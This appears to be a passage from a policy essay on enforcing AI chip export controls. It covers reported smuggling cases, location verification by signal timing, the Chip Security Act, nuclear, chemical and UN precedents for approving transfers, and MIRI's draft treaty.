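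The checks after delivery came too late to stop the $510 million of servers from leaving. Supermicro's audit came about three months after they left, and the Commerce Department's inspection about seven months after. Both checks also relied on evidence that is easy to fake. Dummy servers can pass an inspection that only counts boxes and reads stickers. Inspectors could instead switch on a random sample of servers and read the identity stored in each chip, a test that a dummy could not pass but that would take longer.

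A smaller case has already ended in convictions, with Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleading guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Justice Department's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s in about eight months. Epoch, relying on the plea deal, counts only 1,776 of the chips as having reached China. These were exports from the United States, so the failure came before any re-export rule could apply.

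### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to press reports quoted by Epoch. Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 might have gone to China, or they might have been in storage, in transit or with a lawful buyer. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none were smuggled.

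The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to AFP's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and federal agents visited the company in Singapore and interviewed one of its executives. CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that local police or other law enforcement officers took part in the visit. Their involvement shows how much BIS depends on the host country. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

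When the two departments confirmed the investigation in November 2026, they referred to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" and announced no charges. Their statement did not accuse Nvidia of wrongdoing, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). So far, nobody has proved in court that Megaspeed sent any chips to China.

Whatever happened to the chips, nobody outside the company had to track them after delivery. Someone found the gap only by comparing import records with a count at the sites.

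Stopping further sales also proved difficult. According to Bloomberg findings reported in Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026), Megaspeed had imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia said it had cut the company off. Some may have already been in the supply chain or come from server makers that sell Nvidia's chips. A "no sell" list binds only the company that keeps it. If BIS had put Megaspeed on its Entity List, every seller subject to US law would have needed a licence to supply it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, State and Defense had for months favoured listing the company, according to Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

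Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December to explain his department's handling of chip exports. He withdrew, then agreed to a later date after the chairman threatened to compel him, according to ChinaTechNews's *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Testify on Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

### Eleven officers abroad

BIS had only 11 export control officers abroad in 2025, according to the findings of a House bill that congress.wiki summarises. The bill would require at least 20. The agency's head told Congress that its 2026 budget request would bring the number to 30, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025). Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request FY2027* describes a further request for 40 more officers abroad and nearly 290 enforcement agents. Congress may not fund these requests,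 and new officers need time to learn a region.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Officers stationed abroad did about 88 percent of them, or roughly 150 each if there were 11 officers all year. Only 54 checks were done before shipment. Together, the checks covered everything BIS controls, from aircraft parts to chemicals. The agency also handled about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025.

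Epoch's figures imply a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Even if BIS had used all 1,786 of its post-shipment checks on AI chips, each check would have had to cover more than 12,000 H100-equivalents. That ratio overstates the problem, because much of the stock is in the United States and one visit to a large data centre can cover tens of thousands of chips. A few dozen officers could probably visit most of the big foreign sites every year. Rented warehouses and newly formed trading companies would be harder to check, because they may no longer have the chips, or may not exist, when an officer arrives.

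More visits would help less if BIS chose them badly. The *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, examined checks relating to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Specialists searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, with spreadsheets. One looked back 12 months and another up to five years, and most of those interviewed did not know or use the agency's main guide to choosing targets. Of 676 checks, 94 ended as "unverified", meaning the officer could not complete the check, for example because they could not find the buyer or the goods. Staff did not always follow up on bad results. The audit didn't cover chips, and BIS may have improved since, but chip checks go through the same office.

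### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Timing a chip's replies to a server can give evidence of the chip's location, because no signal travels faster than light. If each chip contained a secret key that its owner could not read, a trusted server in Singapore could send the chip a random number and measure how long it took to sign the number with its key and return it. That time would limit how far the chip could be from the server. Because the number is random, nobody could prepare the answer in advance.

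Light in ordinary optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer comes back after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal had to go there and back. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. (Radio links and some newer fibres are up to half as fast again, so a cautious server would assume 1,500 kilometres, which still rules out Shenzhen.)

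A fast response can show that a chip is close to the server, but a slow one cannot show that it is far away, because it might come from Shenzhen or from a Malaysian data centre with a congested network. A smuggler can delay a response but cannot make it arrive sooner than the distance allows. The servers also have to be close enough to the chips to tell which side of a border they are on. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a response within about one millisecond to rule out a move across the border.

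A chip that is switched off or disconnected can't respond to a location check, so the rule's drafters have to decide how to treat a missing response, just as they do when an official misses a deadline. Smugglers will simply disconnect their chips if there is no consequence, but treating every missing response as a breach would force honest operators to explain every power cut. A reasonable rule might allow a few weeks without a response before requiring an inspection.

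The method also depends on how well the chip protects its key. Someone who copied the key could answer from a computer in Malaysia while the chip ran in China. The test also doesn't identify who is using the chip. A company in Beijing could rent a chip in Malaysia that passed every test, so BIS would still need customer records to enforce its remote access rule. But the test would have exposed the dummy servers in the Supermicro case, because they had no working chips to answer it.

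### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of location check on exported AI chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification", as far as practicable, of whether a chip has been diverted. A chip already abroad would be covered only when it was moved or sold again.

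The bill lets the department choose the mechanism. It could require signals from the chip, inspections of the site or statements from the company, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). These differ greatly in reliability, since a company statement is the sort of document that Company-1 allegedly falsified. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, makes an objection that the Supermicro allegations support, which is that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than surprise inspections and so would give a dishonest operator time to prepare.

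The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this. If Foster is right, the industry's arguments about cost and customers' trust are stronger than its argument about feasibility.

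As introduced, the bill also required companies with a licence or other authorisation to export the chips to report diversion. A company would have to tell BIS promptly if it got credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, that it had gone to the wrong user or that someone had tampered with its security mechanism. This notification duty applies after the transfer and, like Malaysia's 30-day notice, depends on what the trader knows, so it gives companies a reason not to look for diversion. It would be much stronger if the chips also sent regular signals, because the company would then receive the information even if it did not look for it.

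The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. It is one of three chip security bills that Congress may add to the annual defence authorisation act, which almost always passes. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills that committee members want in the defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The group probably includes this bill.

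### What nuclear accounts add

If Megaspeed's 136,000 chips had been nuclear fuel under IAEA safeguards, inspectors would have checked them against the host government's accounts. A shortfall of 50,000 items would have led to formal questions that the government had a legal duty to answer. Governments that import chips usually have no such duty. Once smuggled chips reach China, Chinese authorities have little reason to help, because selling them is not illegal under Chinese law, according to Epoch.

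Chips would be easier to account for than uranium in one respect. Enrichment plants mix uranium from many suppliers, so governments have to track shares of a batch, but a chip remains a single object with its own serial number and, if the maker provides one, its own key. A register of 22 million chips would be a small database. Keeping each entry accurate after the sale would be harder, and the United States failed to do this even for highly enriched uranium.

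To enforce either a right of consent or a duty of notice, BIS needs a record of which chips should be at which site. Without one, it cannot tell a company that never moved its chips from one that moved them without asking or giving notice. If a chip is missing from its recorded site, that is evidence of a breach under either rule, and an investigator can ask the owner to explain without first proving where the chip went.

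The record also has to be current. Company-1 allegedly sent half a billion dollars of servers to China in about three weeks, so a yearly inventory could miss a loss of that size for almost a year. A weekly signal from each chip could reveal the loss while some of the servers were still in the warehouse.

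## What an international body can block

BIS can't stop a lorry in Malaysia without Malaysian help. An international body would depend on governments even more, because it would have no ports or customs officers anywhere. A few international bodies have nevertheless had the legal power to refuse transfers.

Suppose a treaty forbids B to ship its 20 tonnes of fuel to C until an international body approves. B's operator applies to its government for an export licence, and the government puts the proposal to the body. If the body refuses, B's government must withhold the licence and its customs officers must hold the fuel if the operator tries to ship it anyway, steps that only B can take.

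B's government may think the refusal is wrong and issue the licence anyway. The other members can then cut off B's supplies or impose sanctions, provided the body's rules let them act without B's vote. A veto can therefore protect B from punishment for shipping without approval, but it doesn't help B get approval, since another member can still refuse.

### The IAEA's older transfer rule

Before most countries accepted inspection of their whole nuclear programme, the IAEA safeguarded particular shipments and plants. Its rules for doing so are in *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968), known as INFCIRC/66. Paragraph 28 forbids a country from sending safeguarded material abroad "until the Agency has satisfied itself" that at least one of four conditions applies.

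Material may return to the country that supplied it under certain conditions. Small quantities may leave for processing or research. Larger amounts of spent fuel may leave for reprocessing if the countries involved put substitute material under safeguards. Before any other transfer, the agency must arrange to safeguard the material at its destination or accept another inspectorate's safeguards there.

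B's fuel comes to 40.5 effective kilograms, well over the small-quantity limit of one, so C would need safeguards. Paragraph 28 sets no deadline, so if the agency and C are still negotiating when the ship is ready, the fuel stays in B. A notice under INFCIRC/153 would never delay the shipment.

The agency can't use this power to choose B's customers. Once the safeguards are arranged, paragraph 28 gives it no ground to refuse, even if every government on its Board distrusts C. The rule works like the Zangger Committee's conditional ban, except that the agency decides whether the condition is met.

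Paragraph 28 binds a country only if that country's own safeguards agreement includes it. Agreements based on INFCIRC/66 remain in force in India, Israel and Pakistan. The number of refusals is not public, and paragraph 14 largely bars the agency from publishing what it learns through safeguards. Refusals are probably rare, because a government that knows the condition will arrange the safeguards before its exporter signs a contract.

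Article XII of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, gives the agency broader powers on paper. For projects under its safeguards, the agency can approve the means of reprocessing spent fuel. It can also require countries to deposit any plutonium they don't need for specified peaceful uses, "in order to prevent stockpiling". If a country asked for its plutonium back for such a use, the agency would have to return it promptly.

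If the agency had used this power, B could not have sent C plutonium stored in the agency's vault. But governments never set up the vault. A group of experts discussed international plutonium storage from 1978 to 1982 and failed to agree on a scheme. Article XII also lets the agency withdraw supplied material from a country that breaks its safeguards agreement and won't correct the breach, but that country would still have to let inspectors in.

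### Euratom's power over exports

The European Union has a stronger version, which dates from the Euratom Treaty of 1957. Its Supply Agency has the first right to buy uranium, thorium and plutonium produced in the member states, and the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts for them. Under Article 59, if the agency doesn't buy a producer's uranium, the producer may sell it outside the Union only with the European Commission's authorisation. The Commission may authorise the sale only if the buyer satisfies it that "the general interests of the Community will be safeguarded".

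Article 62 sets a stricter rule for enriched uranium and plutonium produced in the Union. The Supply Agency itself exports them, again with the Commission's authorisation. Neither article sets a deadline for that authorisation, so a producer that receives no reply can't lawfully export. A company that objects to how the Supply Agency uses its contract powers can take the matter to the Commission, which has one month to decide.

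The Commission decides by a majority of its members, who are supposed to act independently of their home governments, so no country has a veto. National officers still control the border, but Union law binds companies directly. A government that ignored the rules could be taken to the Court of Justice, which can impose fines.

In a well-documented use of its contract power, the Supply Agency concluded a German utility's uranium import contract in January 1994 only on condition that the uranium did not come from the former Soviet republics. The utility, Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems, challenged the condition and lost in 1997, and again on appeal in 1999. The case shows that the agency can impose its terms on an unwilling company, but it involved an import and is little evidence of how often the Commission refuses exports.

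Euratom can do this because its members have accepted a common court and common law across much of their economies. The United States and China have no such shared court or law, so an AI agreement between them that copied Article 59 would lack the means to enforce it.

### Holds on Iraq's imports

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the UN Security Council imposed an embargo and had a committee of its 15 members supervise it. From 1996, the oil-for-food programme let Iraq sell oil to buy food, medicine and other civilian goods. The committee reviewed many of the purchase contracts individually, and any member could put one "on hold", as Reuters' *Washington Blocks* (2002) describes.

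A contract went ahead if no member objected in time, but a hold had no time limit. Once the United States had placed a hold, other members could do little except ask it to reconsider.

Committee members often justified holds by citing missing technical specifications or possible military uses, according to UN News' *Iraq*. In one week of May 2001, the committee released 24 contracts worth $42 million and put on hold another 24 worth $238.4 million. The new holds included diesel locomotives, FM radio equipment and a $147 million electricity contract. The total on hold was then about $3.7 billion.

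By February 2002 the value of the holds had reached a record $5.3 billion, including some $4.6 billion of humanitarian supplies. The United States had placed nearly all of them, so although the power to block was real, in practice one government was using it. When every member can refuse, the strictest member sets the standard for all of them. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) found that American exporters who obtained UN approval almost always got a US licence too, because the US government had such a large part in the UN's decisions.

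The committee also benefited from the UN's control of the account that held Iraq's oil money, an advantage few other bodies have had. A supplier that shipped without approval could not get paid from the account, so the UN could enforce a refusal by not paying, even if the exporter's government disagreed. Trade that bypassed the account, such as the oil Iraq smuggled through its neighbours, was not subject to this control.

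In May 2002 the Council limited members' holds to items on a published list of goods with possible military uses. Other civilian goods no longer needed the committee's approval. The backlog shrank slowly. In the first weeks, officials approved 55 held contracts, worth some $40 million, after finding that they contained nothing on the list. In August the UN still counted 2,020 others, worth about $5.08 billion, that the committee had earlier put on hold.

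The reviewers also missed abuses they weren't looking for. GAO's *United Nations* (2006) found that contract checks concentrated on dual-use items while Iraq inflated prices and collected kickbacks from suppliers. UN staff reported high-priced contracts to the committee, according to the Independent Inquiry Committee's *Management of the Oil-for-Food Programme*. That inquiry eventually estimated the kickbacks at about $1.5 billion. A body that checks the goods may not notice who is profiting from the sale, and a chip regulator that looked only at technical specifications could similarly miss a front company.

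### The Iran procurement channel

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers created the most carefully timed approval system of this kind. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and in return could buy nuclear and dual-use goods if the UN Security Council approved each sale in advance. The Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) endorsed the deal and made the arrangement binding on all UN members.

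*JCPOA Annex IV*, published by the EU's diplomatic service, describes the procedure for reviewing proposed sales to Iran. If a German company wanted to sell Iran a machine tool on the suppliers' dual-use list, Germany sent the proposal to the Security Council, which passed it to a working group of Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and Iran. An EU official coordinated the group but had no vote on sales.

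Each participant had 20 working days to approve or reject the sale, and any of them could ask for 10 more. If nobody had rejected it after 30 working days, the coordinator recommended approval, even if some participants had never answered.

A single rejection could stop a sale. Two participants could then refer the proposed sale within five working days to the Joint Commission, the body that oversaw the deal, which had another 10 working days to decide by consensus. Because the country that had rejected the sale also sat on the commission, the others could try to persuade it but could not outvote it.

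The Security Council then made the final decision. Its members normally had at least five working days to object, and silence counted as agreement, though any member could ask for a vote (UN Security Council, 2016). A disputed proposal could therefore take 50 working days, or ten weeks, from start to finish.

*Fifteenth six-month report of the Facilitator* (Frazier, 2023) reports that five countries had submitted 52 proposals since January 2016. The Council had approved 37 and turned down 5, and the other 10 were withdrawn. The average proposal took 50 calendar days, about the same as the full 30 working days plus five for the Council. That suggests participants often used the extension, although a few very slow cases could have raised the average.

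The channel handled about seven proposals a year. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel*, Germany sent roughly two thirds of the first 16, and they covered goods such as machine tools, capacitors and carbon fibre. Some seem to have involved equipment that Germany had refused to license before the deal.

The supplier remained responsible after approval. Germany had to have the right, and the practical ability, to check how Iran used a dual-use item. The deal's working procedures, set out in the JCPOA Joint Commission's *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2016), required the two governments to agree between themselves how those checks would work. Iran also had to give the IAEA access to the places where it meant to use trigger list items.

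Some goods, including certain equipment for light-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor, needed only a notification. In the first half of 2023, the Council received ten such notifications and no new proposals for approval.

### When the seller or buyer has a veto

Resolution 2231 also required the Council's advance approval for transfers of missile technology to or from Iran. In 2023 Britain sent the Council evidence that Iran had supplied attack drones to Russia and missile parts to the Houthis in Yemen, and argued that these transfers violated the resolution. Iran and Russia denied it. Frazier records that no country asked for approval of any missile-related transfer during that half-year.

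If Britain was right, the Council had the power to refuse the drone transfer but never got the chance to use it. It could have done little afterwards, because Russia, the alleged buyer, could veto any penalty.

The nuclear deal's negotiators had foreseen a similar problem with Iran's own compliance, so they wrote a "snapback" procedure that reversed the usual effect of a veto. If a participant complained of serious non-performance, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to continue the relief. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China alone could not stop the sanctions from returning.

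France, Germany and Britain used the procedure in August 2025. The sanctions returned on 28 September, as the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports. China and Russia replied that the three countries had no standing to trigger the procedure. They say that all the restrictions ended on 18 October 2025, when Resolution 2231 was due to expire.

The procurement channel had been nearly idle for some time. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, which gave companies with American business a strong reason to avoid Iran. The JCPOA Joint Commission's *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council* (2025) says that the working group met five times between December 2024 and May 2025, bringing its total to 99 meetings, and had no proposals to review.

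If a Chinese company now wanted to sell Iran a listed machine tool, the European governments would say that the old UN sanctions apply, while China would say that no UN restriction exists. Under either view, the procurement channel no longer decides whether the sale can go ahead, and the Chinese government would have to withhold the export licence to block it.

The committee that should supervise the restored sanctions isn't working. According to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), it had no agreed chair, and in April China and Russia rejected the candidates for its panel of experts. In March the Council voted 11 to 2 to hold a briefing on the committee's work. China and Russia opposed the briefing but couldn't veto it, because vetoes don't apply to procedural questions. They could still block any decision in the committee, which works by consensus.

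Snapback determined the outcome of the UN Security Council vote, but it couldn't make Chinese or Russian officials enforce a decision that their governments consider void.

### Chemical weapons and a ban on retransfer

The Chemical Weapons Convention bars some transfers without requiring anyone to make a decision. Its strictest controls cover Schedule 1 chemicals, which include sarin, mustard gas and ricin. A member may send them only to another member, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. The recipient may not retransfer them to a third state.

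Both countries must notify the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that carries out the treaty, at least 30 days before the transfer. The OPCW's staff can't refuse the transfer, and if they don't respond, the chemical leaves on the planned date. Both countries also report the transfer in their annual declarations, so the staff can compare the two accounts.

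Suppose A sends B's laboratory ten milligrams of sarin to test gas detectors, and four are left over. The laboratory can't pass them to C, even if C is a member with an equally good reason to want them. C has to get its own supply from A, with a new notice. This rule suits a substance that laboratories need in tiny amounts and that is hardly traded, but a similar ban on AI chips would end the second-hand market.

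The treaty originally required 30 days' notice for every amount, which caused problems for laboratories that use saxitoxin, a Schedule 1 poison, to test shellfish for contamination. Since 1999, members have been able to send up to five milligrams of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic purposes if they notify the OPCW by the time of the transfer. A fixed notice period needs exceptions like this so that harmless users don't have to wait as long as everyone else.

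The table compares the bodies' powers.

| Body | Who can refuse | Time limit | If nobody acts | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA under INFCIRC/66 | The agency, if none of the four conditions applies | None | The material stays | Refusals not public |
| European Commission under Euratom | The Commission, by majority | None for authorising an export | The material stays | Courts upheld the Supply Agency's 1994 condition on an import |
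| Iraq sanctions committee, before the 2002 reform | Any of 15 members | None on a hold | An unchallenged contract goes ahead; a held one stays blocked | $5.3 billion on hold in February 2002 |
| Iran procurement channel | Any participant, or the Security Council | 30 working days, or 45 with a referral, then at least 5 in the Council | The sale goes ahead | 37 approved, 5 refused, 10 withdrawn by June 2023 |
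| OPCW | Nobody | 30 days' notice | The transfer goes ahead | No refusals, because it has no such power |

### Permission to sell and a duty to sell

A body that can refuse a sale usually can't order one. The Council's approval let the German company sell Iran a machine tool, but Germany could still deny a licence and the company could change its mind. After 2018 Iran had a channel for getting purchases approved, but almost nobody was willing to sell. For a buyer that has accepted limits in exchange for trade, the body's inability to order a sale matters as much as its power to refuse one.

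Euratom comes closest to a duty to sell. Producers in the member states must offer their material to the Supply Agency, and Article 61 obliges the agency to meet all orders unless legal or material obstacles prevent it. But since 1960, users and producers have negotiated most contracts directly, and the agency then concludes or acknowledges them.

The IAEA also bought its own fuel so that it could guarantee supply. Since 2019 it has kept a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries whose normal supply fails for reasons unrelated to technology or price. A body that wanted to guarantee its members access to AI chips would probably have to own some chips, or sign contracts with companies that do.

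### MIRI's draft agreement

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would give an international body more power over chips than the IAEA has ever had over uranium (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). MIRI is an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks. No government has adopted the treaty, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

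The draft would create a technical body to track chips and an executive council to oversee it. At first the council would have only two members, the United States and China. Under Article V, a country would give at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, "whether domestic or international". The article continues: "The CTB must approve any transfer before it proceeds." (CTB stands for Coalition Technical Body.)

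Under Article VI, the technical body would apply "a presumption of approval" for sales between members and "a presumption of denial" for sales to outsiders. Chipmaking equipment would have no presumption of approval, even between members. Each transfer would need the whole council's agreement, after an assessment of the risk that the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the treaty.

The draft requires case-by-case consent with advance notice. It sets no deadline for the technical body's answer, so the 14 days are a minimum wait, and the chips can't be transferred if the body doesn't answer. A presumption of approval would not fix this, because it doesn't require officials to decide by a certain date. The Iran channel had a rule for participants who didn't answer, and this draft would need one too if sales between members are meant to be routine.

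Delay matters more for chips than for uranium, which can be stored indefinitely. If a chip has a useful life of four years, the Iran channel's average wait of 50 days would use up more than 3 percent of it.

The number of requests would also be far larger. Epoch puts the world stock at roughly 22 million H100-equivalents. If a tenth of that changed hands or moved in a year, in lots of 1,000, the technical body would have 2,200 transfers to approve, about 300 times as many as the Iran channel handled in a year. Article V sets no minimum size for a transfer, so read literally it covers a single chip, although it also lets people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites.

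### Two vetoes over every chip

Under Article III, each member of the council "has veto power over decisions by the CTB". A member can use this veto to block a transfer, but not to authorise one. If the CTB approved the sale of 10,000 chips to a data centre in Shanghai, the United States could veto the approval and stop the sale. If the CTB refused the sale, China could veto the refusal, but the sale still couldn't go ahead because Article V requires an approval.

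Because the rule covers domestic transfers, China could also stop an American company from moving chips between Texas and Ohio, and the United States could stop a company from moving chips between Beijing and Shenzhen. The draft doesn't require either government to give a reason or to lift its veto after a set time. The Iraq committee worked in a similar way, and a single member held up billions of dollars of goods. Under the draft, each government could retaliate against the other's holds, which might restrain both or might leave every large transfer blocked.

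The council has two members and acts only by consensus, so either member can block a decision. Scher and colleagues say that it emulates the IAEA's Board of Governors, but the resemblance is slight, because the Board has 35 members and decides by vote, without vetoes. The council is closer to the UN Security Council, though it has no other members to put pressure on a holdout.

A country outside the council would have to carry out decisions it had no vote on. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on leading chips. If ASML wanted to sell one to an American factory, the Dutch government would have to withhold the licence unless Washington and Beijing both agreed.

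Taiwan is an even harder case because it makes most of the world's AI chips but probably couldn't join as a state, since China doesn't recognise its government. The draft suggests copying Taiwan's arrangement with the IAEA. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but the IAEA applies safeguards there through a three-way agreement with the United States. That precedent covers inspection, so it doesn't show that Taiwanese customs officers would hold a shipment because Beijing had vetoed it.

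### Disabling the chips

Article VII of the draft mentions "remote deactivation capabilities" that would let the executive council disable chips if it couldn't verify that their owner was complying. This goes beyond every nuclear precedent, since uranium can't be disabled remotely. If the mechanism worked, the body could enforce a refusal without waiting for the government that held the chips to act.

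The council's power to disable chips would be most useful against smugglers and smaller countries. The council acts by consensus, so the United States and China could each stop it from disabling their own chips. The necessary hardware doesn't yet exist in a form that could resist a capable government. Scher and colleagues think it would take another two to five years to develop, and they would rely on inspectors at the sites until then.

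If one of the two powers shipped chips without approval, the other would have to respond outside the body. The draft seems to be written with this in mind, since it lets each side continue its own intelligence gathering and concentrates chips at known sites, partly so that other countries could disable a site if its owner tried to build superintelligence. That may deter a breach, but the deterrent would be one government's threat against another rather than a decision by the international body.

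The exception for emergencies could also weaken the rule. Emergency transfers "for safety or security reasons" would need only a notification as soon as practicable, and the draft doesn't specify who decides what counts as an emergency. A government that expected a veto could move its chips first and cite security as the reason. The technical body would then verify only that the transfer had happened as reported.

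The draft treats access to chips as a reason for countries to join, but a presumption of approval doesn't oblige anyone to sell. The United States could keep its own licensing rules and refuse a member that the technical body had approved. Brazil, for example, could accept inspectors in its data centres, get permission to buy, and still find no seller, as Iran did.

### Proposals that leave the decision with governments

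*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025, also compares AI chips to the materials for weapons of mass destruction. It proposes that governments track the most capable chips and keep them from terrorists and hostile states. But it relies mainly on national export controls and security features in the chips, not on an international body with the power to approve sales. Each government would still refuse sales through its own licensing office, and a buyer that thought a refusal unfair would have nowhere to appeal outside that government.

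In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to set up something much weaker: a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a regular dialogue among governments. The panel's reports are to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Neither the panel nor the dialogue receives notices of chip transfers, whereas the OPCW is notified of transfers of even a few milligrams of sarin.

That weakness made the panel easier to create, because no government had to give up a sale, open a data centre to inspectors or bargain over a veto. MIRI's draft would ask the United States and China to accept each other's veto over chip movements within their own borders, a condition no nuclear supplier has ever accepted for its own fuel.

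## Choosing a transfer rule for an AI chip agreement

Governments that would not accept MIRI's two vetoes could still agree on a milder rule for chip transfers, and they would face most of the same drafting questions. They would first have to decide which chips the agreement covers, because that determines how many transfers anyone has to report or review.

### Which chips, and how many

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that an agreement based on hardware controls needs a computing-power threshold and a list of chip types to track. The paper considers only AI accelerators, the chips built for data centres, and leaves open whether gaming cards could also be used to break an agreement.

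The drafter can define the chips a rule covers by model name or by a performance threshold. Customs officers can check a model name easily, but a new model stays outside the rule until somebody adds it. A threshold covers new models automatically, but after some years it may also cover ordinary office computers. The best approach is probably to put the threshold in a technical annex that members can amend quickly and have a committee publish the list of models that meet it.

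Quantity thresholds differ by a factor of about 100. Scher and colleagues propose the lowest, a limit of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips needed no licence, and the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that the "overwhelming majority" of orders were that small. The draft US rule of March 2026 set a threshold at 1,000 chips, according to Alper and Nellis of Reuters. Smaller installations could avoid a licence if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer ran software that stopped the chips from linking into a larger cluster.

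The table shows how long each quantity of H100s would take to complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the size above which MIRI's draft would ban training. The estimates are based on chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed and costing about $31,000 each.

| H100s | Source of the figure | Cost | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | MIRI's draft | $0.5 million | 5 years |
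| 760 | US limit on computing power for Chinese customers, November 2026 | $24 million | 38 days |
| 1,000 | US draft of March 2026 | $31 million | 29 days |
| 1,700 | AI Diffusion Rule | $53 million | 17 days |

Only the lowest threshold would seriously hinder a banned training run. The higher thresholds make sense if the aim is to stop large numbers of chips from reaching a particular country. An agreement that limits training also needs a way to check how people use the chips they already have.

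C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) gives a reason for caution about exempting universities. C4ADS, a research group that investigates illicit networks, found contracts from July 2025 to January 2026 in which Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips, often as part of large mixed orders. These purchases are a tiny part of the smuggling problem, but they suggest that an exemption should depend on quantity and destination rather than academic status. Sellers should also report exempt shipments afterwards, so that nobody can repeat Iran's argument that a small import needed no report.

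### Rented computing power

If the agreement covers only physical movements, a company that can't buy chips will rent them. In January 2026, the US House voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would give BIS clearer authority to regulate remote access alongside exports and re-exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

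Treating every rental as a transfer would be unworkable because cloud customers start and stop jobs all day. BIS's November rule instead bases its test on the data centre's use of its chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a lighter option, in which large computing providers notify the US government of large data centres and cloud jobs.

A drafter could also count a rental as a transfer once a customer and its affiliates have used a set number of chip-hours within a year. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 700,000 H100-hours, so a threshold of 350,000 would trigger a notice halfway through. But 40 H100s running all year would also reach that threshold, so the body would receive a great many notices. If the agreement aims only at the largest developers, the threshold could be a hundred times higher.

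### Who decides, and by when

The decision to approve a transfer can rest with the supplier's government, the buyer's government or an international body. Another option is a shared list of countries to which no member may export chips without permission. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this as, in effect, a licence from an international authority. Members then debate the list once instead of debating every shipment. But a country list doesn't separate legitimate buyers, such as hospitals, from front companies, so someone still has to examine individual buyers in the listed countries. The supplier's government is usually best placed to do this.

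Every party that helps decide on a transfer should have access to the same information about it. GAO (2025) found that other US departments could not easily get all of BIS's information about an application. Their officials sometimes recommended refusal just to start the dispute procedure, which would give them access to the rest. Governments that distrust each other would have even more reason to object just to get information.

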